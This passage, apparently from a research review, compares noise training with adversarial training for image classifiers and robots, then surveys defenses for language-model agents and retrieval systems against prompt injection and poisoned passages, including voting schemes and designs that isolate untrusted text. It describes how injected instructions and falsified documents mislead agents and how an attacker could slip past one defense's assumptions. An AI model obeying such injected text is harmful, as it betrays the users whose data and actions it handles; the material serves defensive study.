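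Kireev and colleagues showed this problem in a model trained only on noisy images, all with σ = 0.05. Its loss was lowest when the test noise was just below that level and rose on cleaner images. The model had come to depend on a particular amount of noise, much as Jakobi's controllers could come to rely on noise that never varied. Leaving half of the training images clean largely solved this and raised accuracy on common corruptions from 80.5% to 85.0%, compared with 74.6% for ordinary training.

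The best adversarially trained model reached 83.4% on the same corruptions, so well-mixed noise prepared models at least as well for disturbances that no adversary had chosen. Adversarial training also had to use much smaller disturbances than usual to do this well. Accuracy on corruptions was 82.7% when training allowed each pixel to change by 1/255 of the full range, but 73.8% at the standard limit of 8/255, which was slightly worse than with no special training. The model that best resists an adversary may therefore be a poor choice for handling ordinary corruptions.

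### How adversarial training works

For images, the most common way to search for the worst disturbance is projected gradient descent. For each batch of training images, it works like this:

1. Start from the original image, or from a random point within the allowed limit.
2. Compute how the loss would respond to a small change in each pixel.
3. Change the pixels a little in the direction that increases the loss.
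4. If the total change exceeds the limit, bring it back to the nearest allowed image.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, often seven to ten times.
6. Update the model's parameters so that it does better on the resulting image, with the original label.

The search then restarts on the next batch, against the updated model. This repeated search is the main difference from training on a fixed collection of attacks. As the model learns to resist one disturbance, the search moves on to others that still work.

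The search is slow because every step needs a full forward and backward pass through the network. In *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing*, Shafahi, Ghiasi and colleagues (2019) estimate that training against strong attacks takes 10 to 100 times as long as ordinary training. Their main comparison was with a CIFAR-10 model that Aleksander Madry and colleagues had trained for 80,000 rounds with a seven-step search, which took as much computing time as 640,000 ordinary rounds. A one-step search only doubles the computing time, but it sometimes produces a model that resists the one-step attack and fails against longer searches.

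Accuracy on clean images also suffers. A large retest by Croce and Hein (2020), *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, found that Madry and colleagues' model classified 87.1% of clean images correctly, compared with about 95% for ordinary models. Under attack, it classified 44.0% correctly, which is far better than an undefended model's score of close to zero but still less than half.

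Finally, adversarial training protects against the disturbances in its allowed set but may not protect against others. Ford and colleagues examined an adversarially trained MNIST model that strongly resisted small changes to each pixel. When they corrupted a fifth of the pixels with "pepper" noise, its accuracy was 27.5%, while a model with ordinary training scored 81.4%. This is probably because the adversarially trained model had learned to round each pixel to black or white, which removes small changes but not large ones. So adversarial training can also teach a shortcut if the set of disturbances allows one.

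### Noise with softer labels

Shafahi and colleagues gave the best defense of random noise. They accepted that noise did little on its own, but thought it could match adversarial training when combined with label smoothing, which also takes little compute. A training target normally assigns 100% to the right category, and label smoothing spreads some of that probability across all the categories. In one of their more extreme settings with ten categories, the right one got 14.5% and each of the others got 9.5%.

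Their reasoning starts from a simple approximation. A classifier gives each category a score, called a logit, and picks the highest. If *z* with subscript *y* is the score of the right category and *z* with subscript *k* that of a rival, the smallest change per pixel that lets the rival win is about

$$\epsilon \approx \frac{z_y - z_k}{\lVert \nabla_x z_y - \nabla_x z_k \rVert_1}$$

The fraction's numerator is the correct category's lead, and its denominator is how quickly an adversary can reduce that lead by changing pixels. Adversarial training shrank both, but it shrank the denominator much more. Label smoothing discourages large leads, so Shafahi and colleagues hoped it would have the same effect. On its own, it did shrink the denominator, but the lead collapsed too, so the model was no harder to fool. When they added Gaussian noise, the denominator fell dramatically and the model became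 much harder to fool.

On MNIST, under a 40-step attack, a model trained with label smoothing alone got every image wrong, and one trained with noise alone got about 12% right. One model trained with both got 77% right, compared with 93% for adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, the best results came from combining noise with logit squeezing, which is similar to label smoothing but penalizes large scores directly. One such model scored 49% to 53% under two 20-step attacks, slightly above the adversarially trained model. It was also more accurate on clean images and took much less computation to train.

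But a defense can score well because the attack is weak. Gradient-based searches follow the local slope of the loss, and some training methods make the loss so uneven that the search gets stuck, even though harmful disturbances are nearby. Shafahi and colleagues checked for this by running a longer attack on one of their logit-squeezed models. A thousand steps lowered its accuracy from 52% to 41%, and they conceded that it was less robust than the adversarially trained model under this attack.

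Others had already found a much bigger drop. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, attacked models trained with noise and logit squeezing, using larger steps and up to 10,000 random starting points per image. Label smoothing without noise was no safer. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness*, tried a range of attacks on it, and the most effective one chose its starting points more cleverly. These are the accuracies under standard attacks and under the strongest ones:

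| Test | Training | Standard attack | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosbach and colleagues, MNIST | Noise and logit squeezing | 70.6% | 5.0% |
| | Adversarial | 95.2% | 88.0% |
| Mosbach and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | Noise and logit squeezing | 27.0% | 1.7% |
| | Adversarial | 16.0% | 6.7% |
| Fu and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | Label smoothing, no noise | 74.8% | 0.15% |
| | Adversarial | 51.2% | 49.1% |

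Mosbach and colleagues allowed changes to CIFAR-10 images twice as large as Fu and colleagues did, which explains why even adversarial training did badly in their tests. In both sets of CIFAR-10 results, the defense that needed less compute looked better than adversarial training until researchers attacked it properly.

Low-compute methods such as label smoothing may still help. *Constraining Logits by Bounded Function for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) describes tests with an attack that uses random search instead of gradients, so an uneven loss should not weaken the attack. Two CIFAR-10 models with label smoothing kept 27.6% and 38.4% accuracy, while similar models without it fell below 1%. But the attack was limited to 5,000 tries per image, and adversarially trained models scored 54% or more against it.

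None of these outside tests used Shafahi and colleagues' exact combination of noise and label smoothing, so they do not refute it directly. But the accuracy of the most similar defense collapsed on two sets of images, and it would be unwise to rely on the combination without a similar test. Many other defenses of the period also did worse when retested. Croce and Hein retested 49 models and, for all but one, measured lower accuracy than the original papers had reported. The drop was more than 30 percentage points for eight models, but only three points for Madry and colleagues' adversarially trained model.

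### An opponent who pushes a robot

The arithmetic is similar for a robot, with time steps in place of pixels. If each push changes the speed of a cart with no controller on a frictionless track by one unit, 400 pushes in random directions will typically change it by about 20 units, while an opponent who always pushes the same way can change it by 400. A working controller would correct for a steady push, so a clever opponent would vary the pushes, for example by waiting until a walking robot has one foot in the air. Random pushes rarely produce such a sequence, so training with them gives the robot little practice at handling it.

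An engineer can apply adversarial training here by adding a second learned policy that controls the pushes and earns a reward when the robot does badly. The engineer trains the two policies in turn, so the second keeps searching for weaknesses in the latest version of the robot's controller. The engineer has to limit the strength of the pushes, since no controller can stay upright against unlimited force. If the limit is too high, the robot may never learn to walk.

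The same opponent can serve purely as a test. A controller that survives thousands of random trials in simulation may still have a weakness to some sequence of small pushes that topples the robot, and a search is much more likely to find that sequence than another thousand random trials are. This weakness matters more for a robot that works near people who might try to knock it over than for one in a warehouse, where nobody is trying to. It still matters in the warehouse if ordinary work can produce a harmful sequence, such as repeated bumps from the same conveyor.

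### What changes for text

Much of this mathematics has no direct equivalent for text, because a program can't change a word by a tiny amount the way it can change a pixel's brightness. A search can use the gradient to choose which words to replace, but it then has to test actual words, and a promising replacement may do nothing. This makes adversarial training harder for text, but it also makes the attacker's search harder.

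Text also lacks an agreed measure of how small a disturbance is. In the *Titanic* example, changing one digit produces the false total, while the definition of a ship adds a whole sentence and does no harm. Counting changed characters would therefore rate the harmless change as the larger disturbance. Measuring the change in meaning would be better, but different measures give different rankings, and a small limit on any of them may still allow a change that makes a different answer correct. In images, by contrast, a limit of 8/255 per pixel hardly ever allows a change that alters the correct label.

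Without such a measure, we can't define σ for text, or an *r* that doubles when σ does. A developer who doubles the number of distractors in training therefore has no formula for how much harder an attacker must work. The factor of √*d* doesn't carry over either, because it comes from adding up thousands of tiny changes, while a text attack can succeed with one well-chosen sentence.

The difference between random sampling and searching does apply to text. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 10⁵⁶ strings of twelve words. Random sampling will almost certainly miss the few that make a particular model fail, but an attacker can start from a sentence that nearly works and improve it. The result on semi-random noise is suggestive, although its proof does not apply to text, because an attacker who plants one document among ten controls only part of the model's input but can choose every word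 of that part.

The image experiments are stronger evidence against training on random distractors than on hard ones, because the noise in those experiments did not depend on the picture or the model. To find hard distractors, a developer searches for passages that resemble the evidence and keeps the ones that mislead the current model, which is a limited form of adversarial training. The image results give some reason to expect this to work better than adding more random text, but only against attacks similar to the ones the search can produce.

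## The case for safeguards beyond training

Security engineers doubt that training alone can stop a persistent attacker. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5, a 2025 model, working as a coding agent that can use tools and act on what it reads. Injected instructions succeeded 4.7% of the time when the attacker had one attempt, 33.6% with ten attempts and 63.0% with a hundred. Repetition helped the attacker a great deal, though less than it would have if each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, which would have given rates of 38% with ten attempts and 99% with a hundred.

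Narisetty and colleagues compare the problem to SQL injection. Websites used to build database commands by pasting in whatever a visitor typed, so a visitor could type a command. Parameterized queries solved this by fixing the structure of the command before adding the visitor's text, which the database then treats only as data. Filters that tried to recognize malicious input did not solve it. Ordinary language has no grammar that would allow the same fix inside a language model, but developers can try to separate instructions from data outside the model.

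Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, also think a system can be secure even if the model inside it is not. They note that adversarial examples in image recognition were still unsolved after more than a decade. A developer can instead combine many answers so that a limited disturbance cannot change the result, or restrict what the system can do.

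### Voting over noisy copies

The best-developed example of combining answers comes from image recognition, and it relies on noise training. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the tightest possible guarantee for the method, which works like this:

1. Train a classifier on images with added Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, keeping the correct labels.
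2. To classify a new image, make many copies, add fresh noise of the same strength to each, and classify them all.
3. Return the most common label, or abstain if its lead could be due to chance.
4. To certify the result, classify a much larger batch of noisy copies (100,000 in the main experiments). From the count, calculate *p*, a lower bound on the winning label's probability that holds with 99.9% confidence.
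5. If *p* is above one half, certify that no change to the image shorter than *R* can alter the winner, where

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the bell-curve function Φ.

The proof considers what happens when an opponent changes the image by δ. This moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. Among all classifiers that give the winning label a probability of *p* before the move, the one that suffers most has a flat boundary at right angles to the move. For that classifier, the label's probability falls to

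$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\lVert\delta\rVert}{\sigma}\right)$$

which stays above one half as long as δ is shorter than *R*. Every other classifier does at least as well.

Ford and colleagues used the same geometry to estimate how far an image is from the nearest error. Here, the guarantee applies to the vote, not to the network that casts the votes. The network may still make a mistake very close to the original image, but one mistake in a small region cannot change the result of a vote over thousands of scattered copies.

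Suppose σ is 0.5 and *p* is 0.99. The guaranteed radius is 0.5 × 2.326, or about 1.16. If the developer doubles the noise to σ = 1, it may hide so much of the picture that *p* falls to 0.80. The radius is then 1 × 0.842, or about 0.84, which is more than a quarter smaller. The radius would have stayed the same if *p* had fallen only to about 0.88.

For scale, a change of length 1 could alter 1,000 pixel values by about 8/255 each. On a 224-by-224-pixel color image, noise with σ = 0.5 is about 167 times as long as the certified radius of 1.16, the same ratio as for the linear classifier. Training on noise this exaggerated therefore supports a worst-case guarantee here, but only against far smaller disturbances and only with the vote.

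Cohen and colleagues measured the trade-off on CIFAR-10. Each entry is the share of test images that the vote classified correctly with a certified radius of at least the length shown. The first column is ordinary accuracy.

| Noise in training and voting | No change | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.12 | 83% | 60% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| σ = 0.25 | 77% | 61% | 42% | 0% | 0% |
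| σ = 0.5 | 66% | 55% | 43% | 22% | 8% |
| σ = 1.0 | 47% | 41% | 34% | 22% | 14% |

The heaviest noise is best only for the largest changes, and with it the system gets more than half of unaltered images wrong.

In another experiment, Cohen and colleagues held the voting noise at σ = 0.5 and varied only the training noise. Certified accuracy was highest when the two matched. Too little training noise seemed to hurt accuracy more than too much, which is a reason to err on the high side but not to exaggerate for its own sake. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes later work that reached larger certified radii by adding adversarial training to the noise, so even here, including disturbances chosen by search worked better than using random noise alone.

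The method is also slow. Certifying one large photograph took 110 seconds, compared with 0.15 seconds for a vote over 100 copies without a certificate. An opponent who cannot change the winner may still be able to make the vote so close that the system abstains.

### Voting over documents

The formula for *R* does not apply directly to text, which has no agreed measure of length. Certificates for RAG instead assume a limit on the number of poisoned passages and let the attacker write anything in them. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced RobustRAG, the first system with such a certificate. The model answers the question separately from each passage or small group of passages, and the system combines the answers. A poisoned passage can corrupt only the answer from its own group.

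Suppose a search returns ten passages for the *Titanic* question, two of them poisoned. For each passage, the model picks a total from a list or says that it doesn't know. Of the eight genuine passages, six lead it to the correct $2.187 billion, one leads it to confuse the film with *Interstellar* and pick $675 million, and one leads it to say that it doesn't know. The attacker does best by adding both poisoned votes to the runner-up, but the right answer still wins by six votes to three. In general, the winner is safe if its lead among the genuine passages, here five, is greater than the number of poisoned ones. If the genuine passages had split four to two, the attacker could have forced a tie, so there would be no certificate.

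Free-form answers are harder to count, because "$2.187 billion" and "about 2.2 billion dollars" are different strings. One version of RobustRAG extracts the keywords from each answer, keeps those that appear in enough answers, and asks the model to answer from the keywords alone. To certify a result, Xiang and colleagues work out which keywords the attacker could push over the threshold, try every combination of them, and record the worst answer. Another version adds up the probabilities that the model assigns to each possible next token when given each passage separately. A probability cannot exceed 1, so each poisoned passage can add at most 1 to a token's total.

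These results are for Llama 2 7B with ten passages, one of them poisoned. Certified accuracy is the share of questions the system answers correctly no matter what the poisoned passage contains.

| Questions | Ordinary RAG, no attack | RobustRAG, no attack | RobustRAG, certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, recent news | 79% | 78% | 69% |
| Short answer, recent news | 61% | 64% | 34% |
| Short answer, Natural Questions | 57% | 56% | 31% |

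The short-answer figures are for the keyword version. The best certified result on short answers was 38%, with the Mistral 7B model. Ordinary RAG has no certified accuracy, since one passage can change any answer. The certified figures may understate RobustRAG's accuracy, because it answered 64% of the short news questions correctly under each of two actual attacks, one with false passages and one with injected instructions. But a stronger attack might lower that score, and only the 34% is guaranteed. Each test used 100 questions.

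RobustRAG requires no special training. Training on distractors could still raise its certified accuracy if it taught the model to find the answer in more of the genuine passages and to give no answer when a passage is useless. Both changes would widen the winning answer's lead, much as noise training raises *p* in randomized smoothing.

### What the certificates assume

RobustRAG's guarantee depends on the attacker controlling only a few passages. That is plausible for a web search, where one person would struggle to take over most of the top results, but less so for a small collection that outsiders can edit. With five of the ten passages poisoned, certified accuracy fell to zero. The genuine passages also have to be right, because if most of them copied the same mistake, the vote would reliably return it.

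Questions that need several passages are a bigger problem. Suppose the user asks whether *Titanic* made more money than *Interstellar*, and the two totals are in different passages. A model that reads one passage at a time may answer "I don't know" ten times, even though the search found both totals. Reading the passages in groups of three helps only if both totals land in the same group. It also leaves only four groups, and two poisoned passages can spoil two of them, so no certificate is possible. Xiang and colleagues tested only questions that a single passage can answer. For other questions, they suggest splitting the question into simpler ones, here one for each film, and holding a separate vote on each.

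*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) combines the passages before the model answers. By default, it retrieves eight passages and forms all 56 possible sets of three. It represents each set as a vector and looks for the smallest region that contains more than half of the vectors. It then takes the set at the center of that region, averages the vectors of its three passages, and gives the result to the model. If one passage is poisoned, 35 of the 56 sets are clean, a majority.

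They compared the two systems under an attack that poisoned one passage in eight. Each cell gives accuracy without an attack, accuracy under attack, and the share of questions on which the attack succeeded. HotpotQA is a set of questions written to require more than one passage.

| Questions and model | Ordinary RAG | RobustRAG | PRA-RAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, Mistral 7B | 61 / 26 / 46% | 67 / 66 / 9% | 60 / 62 / 1% |
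| Natural Questions, Vicuna 7B | 67 / 31 / 45% | 48 / 40 / 8% | 53 / 49 / 1% |
| HotpotQA, Mistral 7B | 55 / 17 / 48% | 57 / 56 / 24% | 49 / 37 / 3% |
| HotpotQA, Vicuna 7B | 55 / 23 / 43% | 44 / 31 / 10% | 50 / 49 / 0% |

PRA-RAG let the fewest attacks succeed, but it was not always the more accurate system. RobustRAG did surprisingly well on HotpotQA with Mistral for a method that reads passages separately, perhaps because the model could answer many of the questions from one passage or from memory. Small differences deserve little weight, because Tan, Zheng and colleagues report PRA-RAG's accuracy on HotpotQA with Mistral and no attack as both 49% and 38%.

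None of the PRA-RAG figures is a certified accuracy. The certificate limits how far poisoned passages can turn the combined vector, but not how much the answer can change. That limit is also loose. With Mistral on Natural Questions, it averaged 1.23 radians (about 70 degrees) under this attack, and vectors 90 degrees apart have zero similarity by this measure.

The majority condition can fail even when most passages are clean. With two poisoned passages among ten, only 56 of the 120 sets of three are clean, so PRA-RAG has no guarantee, though a simple vote can have one. Tan, Zheng and colleagues also report attack success of 3% or less with four poisoned passages among twenty. The condition fails there too, so the theorem cannot explain the low rate.

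The paper's main text says it does not assume that poisoned and clean passages are separated in vector space, but an appendix calls that assumption necessary. An attacker who knew how the defense worked could undermine the assumption by copying a genuine *Titanic* page and changing one digit, which would probably barely change its vector.

### Keeping untrusted text away from actions

Voting over answers does not protect against a hidden command to forward the user's email if a model that reads the command can also send email. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six designs based on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action.

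In the simplest design, the model only translates the user's request into one of a fixed list of actions and never sees the results. A customer service bot could work this way. A more flexible agent writes its plan before it reads anything untrusted. If the user asks it to send today's schedule to their boss, it commits to reading the calendar and then sending one email to the boss. A command hidden in a calendar entry can't add a step or change the recipient.

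Another design uses two models. A privileged model reads the user's request and can use tools, but never receives untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text but has no tools. If the quarantined model finds an email address on a web page, ordinary software stores it under a label such as VAR. The privileged model can then send a message to VAR without receiving the address itself.

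CaMeL, a system of this kind, has the privileged model write a short program from the user's request. *AutoDojo* (2026) explains that CaMeL also checks every use of a tool against rules about where each piece of data came from. A rule might let the agent email a file only to an address the user supplied. Progent, which works with existing agents, checks each use of a tool against a list of permissions. The check follows fixed rules, but a language model writes the permissions and updates them as the agent works, so an attacker could try to mislead that model instead.

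### Measured security and lost usefulness

Most tests of these systems use AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks with injected instructions. Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL, with OpenAI's o3 model, completed 77% of tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and that no attack within its stated scope succeeded. CaMeL used nearly three times as many tokens as the undefended agent. *AgentSys* (2026) tested CaMeL with the weaker GPT-4o-mini and found a much larger drop in task completion. Attack success fell from 30.7% to zero, but the share of tasks completed when there was no attack fell from 63.5% to 30.0%.

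The difference may arise because writing a correct program in advance is hard for current models. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) expects the difference to shrink as models get better at planning and coding. Better planning will not remove every restriction, however. *Please Don't Kill My Vibe* (2025) objects that such designs limit an agent to database queries defined in advance, so developers have to predict what data every future task will need.

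Progent's designers reported a drop in attack success from 39.9% to 1.0%. Narisetty and colleagues repeated the test with a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, and measured a drop from 25.8% to 4.2%. They then wrote an attack tailored to the defense, and it succeeded only 2.6% of the time. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because they tried a single handmade template and no automated search. They warn that nearly all the evidence for such systems comes from fixed lists of attacks, and trained defenses also looked strong on that kind of test until attackers adapted to them.

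*INFUSE* (2026) found less benefit from outside safeguards. It added simplified versions of CaMeL and Progent to agents that run commands on a computer, and neither clearly reduced attack success. Progent also cut usefulness by 64% to 75% on three of the four models measured. The only added defense that measurably improved security was a model trained to resist injected instructions. The simplified versions left out much of the full systems, so the results don't show that CaMeL itself fails, but they do show that a developer can follow the general idea and get little protection, and that training can help where a badly fitted safeguard does not.

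Even a well-built system depends on correct labels for what is trusted. If a user pastes a stranger's text into a request, the system treats the stranger's words as the user's own. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* describes a similar failure between agents, in which an email agent's privileged model reads an injected instruction directly and sends private information to the attacker.

### A false document can still produce a false answer

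The main reply to this view is that restricting an agent's actions doesn't make its answers true. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues concede that a hidden command in the calendar could rewrite the whole body of the email to the boss, though not change the recipient. Similarly, an agent asked to look up what *Titanic* made and send the figure to a colleague could follow its plan exactly, use only the tools it should, and still send the right person a false total of $5.187 billion.

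False data can also mislead an agent without giving it any command. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tested such attacks on agents built on GPT-5.2. The attacks succeeded 23.1% of the time against CaMeL with its normal data tracking. Stricter tracking, which also followed indirect influences, stopped them all, but complete rules are much harder to write for real work than for a test. Strict tracking is also hard to use in RAG because every answer depends on retrieved text, so a rule that blocked any answer influenced by an untrusted page would block nearly everything.

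The problem is serious in ordinary RAG systems. When Fasolino altered one, two or all three of the passages a small model read, the model failed on 35.7%, 54.0% and 72.0%, respectively, of the questions it had previously answered correctly. In many of these cases, it declined to answer instead of repeating the falsehood.

Voting can correct a false total only when enough genuine pages contradict it. For an obscure film, the search may return only one relevant page, and if that page is false, no others can outvote it. Restricting the model's tools doesn't help either, because the user asked for a figure and the model only has to report one. That leaves the model's own ability to notice that the regional figures don't add up or that the source looks doubtful, which training may improve.

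## How much training noise helps before it harms

Developers who use noise to train a model to notice bad evidence have to decide how much to use. Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey (1995) studied this question in robotics. In *Noise and The Reality Gap*, they measured how much the sensors and wheels of a Khepera robot fluctuated, then evolved controllers in a simulator at three noise levels: none, the measured amount, and twice the measured standard deviation.

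### No noise, realistic noise and doubled noise

The robot had to cover ground in an arena without hitting four cardboard cylinders and, in a separate task, drive toward a desk lamp. Jakobi and his coauthors ran evolution five times for each task and noise level, 30 runs in all. They gave every controller two scores out of 10, one for how well it behaved in simulation and one for how closely its behavior on the real robot matched the simulation.

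| Task | Simulated noise | Average quality in simulation | Match with reality, each run | Average match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding obstacles | None | 4.0 | 8, 7, 5, 7, 4 | 6.2 |
| | As measured | 6.0 | 8, 9, 7, 9, 7 | 8.0 |
| | Doubled | 4.8 | 8, 8, 5, 6, 7 | 6.8 |
| Seeking light | None | 6.4 | 4, 6, 8, 4, 6 | 5.6 |
| | As measured | 6.8 | 8, 6, 9, 6, 10 | 7.8 |
| | Doubled | 5.8 | 2, 6, 7, 6, 6 | 5.4 |

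Realistic noise had the best average in every comparison, but the scores are subjective and too few to show whether too much noise is worse than too little. For example, excluding one very bad controller would raise doubled noise's average for matching reality on the light task to 6.25, above the average for no noise.

That controller steered with two light sensors, each driving the wheel on the opposite side. When the robot faced the lamp, the sensors were lit too dimly for both to register at once. In simulation, the heavy noise occasionally pushed both readings up together, and the robot moved forward. The real sensors were steadier, so the real robot jittered from side to side and sometimes backed into the wall behind it. A controller evolved without noise failed for the opposite reason, because it circled the simulated room by turning exactly 90 degrees every time, which a real robot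 never does.

Doubling the noise also made evolution less reliable. Each controller got only two trials of 20 simulated seconds, so a good one could score badly by chance.

Jakobi's 1997 hypothesis avoids these problems by exaggerating only the made-up parts of the simulator and changing the noise from trial to trial. It is compatible with the 1995 result because that experiment doubled the noise on the sensors and motors, which the robot needed for its task.

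The structure of the noise can matter as well as its amount. Meeden (1998), in *Bridging the gap between robot simulations and reality*, found that two real light sensors an inch apart often rose and fell together, with a correlation of 98% in a dim room. Simulators usually gave each sensor independent noise. Meeden evolved controllers with 5% or 10% noise, either independent or partly shared between sensors, and then trained them further on a real robot. On a scale from 0 to 1, the final scores with 5% noise were 0.795 when it was partly shared and 0.763 when it was independent. With 10% noise, they were 0.770 and 0.757. Sharing the noise helped slightly more than halving it, although the differences were small.

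### Ranges that are too wide

Wider randomization ranges are more likely to include the conditions a real robot will meet, but they can reduce performance. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (Cha, Cha and colleagues, 2026) describes choosing a range as balancing these two effects. Randomization can also make a robot cautious. He and Xu consider this worthwhile when engineers don't know the conditions the robot will face and failure would have serious consequences. Otherwise, the caution reduces performance unnecessarily.

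Too much variation can also stop a robot from learning at all. Carvalho and Nolfi (2022), in *The Role of Morphological Variation in Evolutionary Robotics*, measured this by scoring a population of simulated robots twice and comparing the two rankings. If the population has *s* members and robot *i* ranks *aᵢ* the first time and *bᵢ* the second, the impact of the variation is

$$IV = \frac{1}{s}\sum_{i=1}^{s}\frac{|a_i-b_i|}{s-1}$$

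*IV* is 0 when the rankings agree and about 0.333 when they are unrelated, so the share of useful signal is roughly 1 − *IV*/0.333. With large random changes to the starting posture, a one-legged hopping robot's scores contained 25% signal, but a humanoid's contained only 3%. Selection among the humanoids was almost random, and they never learned to walk. When Carvalho and Nolfi cut the variation to about a third, the humanoids walked in most runs.

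Another experiment rewarded robots for every moment they stayed upright, and many learned to stand still. Reducing the variation in starting posture got two of the five types walking, whereas adding more noise to the motors helped. Robots trained with a lot of motor noise did better than robots trained with very little, even in tests with very little, because the noise kept evolution from settling on standing still. Robots also tolerated motor noise much better than variation in starting posture, probably because they could correct for it as they moved. The right amount of noise therefore depended on where it was added, even for the same robot.

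Engineers still set most randomization ranges by experiment, according to He and Xu. Vuong, Vikram and colleagues showed in *How to pick the domain randomization parameters for sim-to-real transfer* (2019) that the choice of ranges strongly affects real-world performance and that searching for better ranges can improve it. The method in *Learning Domain Randomization Distributions for Training Robust Locomotion Policies* (2019) learned the ranges during training, widening them while keeping them within what the simulated robot could handle, and got better results than fixed ranges. In *Active Domain Randomization* (2019), policies trained on selected environments performed more consistently on real robots than those trained on environments drawn uniformly at random.

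### Widening the range as the policy succeeds

The most ambitious test of exaggerated noise in robotics comes from OpenAI. Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, introduced automatic domain randomization, which adjusts the ranges to the policy's performance:

1. Start every setting of the simulator, such as gravity or the size of the cube, at a single value based on measurements of the real robot.
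2. Pick one setting and one end of its range at random. Fix the setting at that end and draw all the others from their current ranges.
3. Run the policy in this simulated world and record how well it does.
4. After enough runs at that end, average the results. If the average is above an upper threshold, move the end outward by a fixed step. If it is below a lower threshold, move the end inward.
5. Between these tests, train the policy on worlds drawn from the current ranges.

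By the end of training, the simulator's ranges were far wider than those in reality. For example, simulated gravity varied from 6 to 14 meters per second squared, although it would always be about 9.8 for the real hand.

Akkaya and colleagues first tested the method on a simpler task, in which the hand had to turn a block to one target position after another, up to 50 times. They summarized the width of the ranges as the average logarithm of the width of each setting's range:

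$$W = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\ln(\text{high}_i-\text{low}_i)$$

where *d* is the number of settings. Doubling every range adds 0.69 to *W*. The table gives the average number of successful turns, over 500 trials in simulation and ten on the real hand.

| Training | *W* | In simulation | On the real hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranges set by hand | at most −0.35 | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| Automatic, after 0.6 days | −0.88 | 21.0 | 1.4 |
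| Automatic, after 4.4 days | −0.14 | 34.4 | 3.2 |
| Automatic, after 13.8 days | 0.13 | 40.5 | 13.3 |
| Automatic, long run | 0.31 | 45.0 | 16.0 |
| Automatic, best long run | 0.39 | 46.7 | 32.0 |

A typical range in the last row is about 3.6 times as wide as in the second, and performance on the real hand kept improving as the ranges widened. But the policies with wider ranges had also trained for longer, and the last two had used more computing power, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of width. The fairest comparison is between the hand-set ranges and the automatic ones after 13.8 days, which had the same training time and computing power. The policy with automatic ranges averaged 13.3, and the one with hand-set ranges averaged 2.7. The hand-set ranges were out of date, though, because OpenAI had since changed both the robot and the simulator. An older policy, with ranges tuned for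 the earlier robot and simulator, had averaged 18.8.

Widening the ranges gradually also sped up learning. When Akkaya and colleagues trained new policies with fixed ranges, wider ranges took longer to learn, and automatic widening was faster than any fixed range. They suspect that a hard enough task with wide enough ranges would be impossible to learn from scratch. Carvalho and Nolfi, however, found no benefit from increasing noise gradually. This may be because they increased it on a fixed schedule, regardless of how well the robots were performing.

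For the Rubik's Cube, ordinary software worked out the moves, and the policy only had to carry them out with the hand. Each trial started with a solved cube and required 43 steps to scramble it, which is as hard as solving it. After two weeks of training, a policy with hand-set ranges averaged 1.8 steps and one with automatic widening averaged 3.8. Neither got halfway in any trial. After months of training on a larger scale, the best policy averaged 26.8 steps, got at least halfway in six of ten trials and finished in two. It used sensors inside the cube to track how far each face had turned. With cameras instead, it averaged 12.8 steps and never finished.

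Memory may be one reason such wide ranges did not make the policy timid, since it allowed the policy to identify which environment it was in, as in the theory of Chen and colleagues. In simulation, later flips of the cube took about 4 seconds each, 1.6 seconds less than the first. When Akkaya and colleagues wiped the policy's memory partway through, it slowed down again. The networks in Carvalho and Nolfi's experiments had no memory.

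The real hand also kept working when people put a rubber glove on it, tied some of its fingers together or poked the cube with a toy giraffe, none of which occurred in training. Akkaya and colleagues did not measure how much these disturbances hurt performance.

### The best noise level for images

Image recognition allows a cleaner test, because a researcher can change the strength of the noise without changing anything else. In *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020) took a network already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and trained it further with Gaussian noise of various strengths. They added noise to half of the images in each batch, so the network also kept training on clean ones.

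They tested it on 15 kinds of corruption, including blur, snow and fog. With pixel values between 0 and 1, the best noise level was about σ = 0.5. The strongest Gaussian noise in the test had σ = 0.38, so the best training noise was exaggerated. These are the results for corruptions other than noise, along with accuracy under an attack that could change each pixel by 0.001, about a quarter of one brightness step in an ordinary image file:

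| Training | Clean images | Corruptions other than noise | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.1% | 42.3% | 18.1% |
| Gaussian noise, five levels from 0.08 to 0.38 | 76.1% | 45.2% | not reported |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.5 | 75.9% | 47.1% | 28.1% |
| Learned noise | 76.0% | 47.7% | 28.6% |
| Adversarial | 60.5% | 32.0% | 58.5% |

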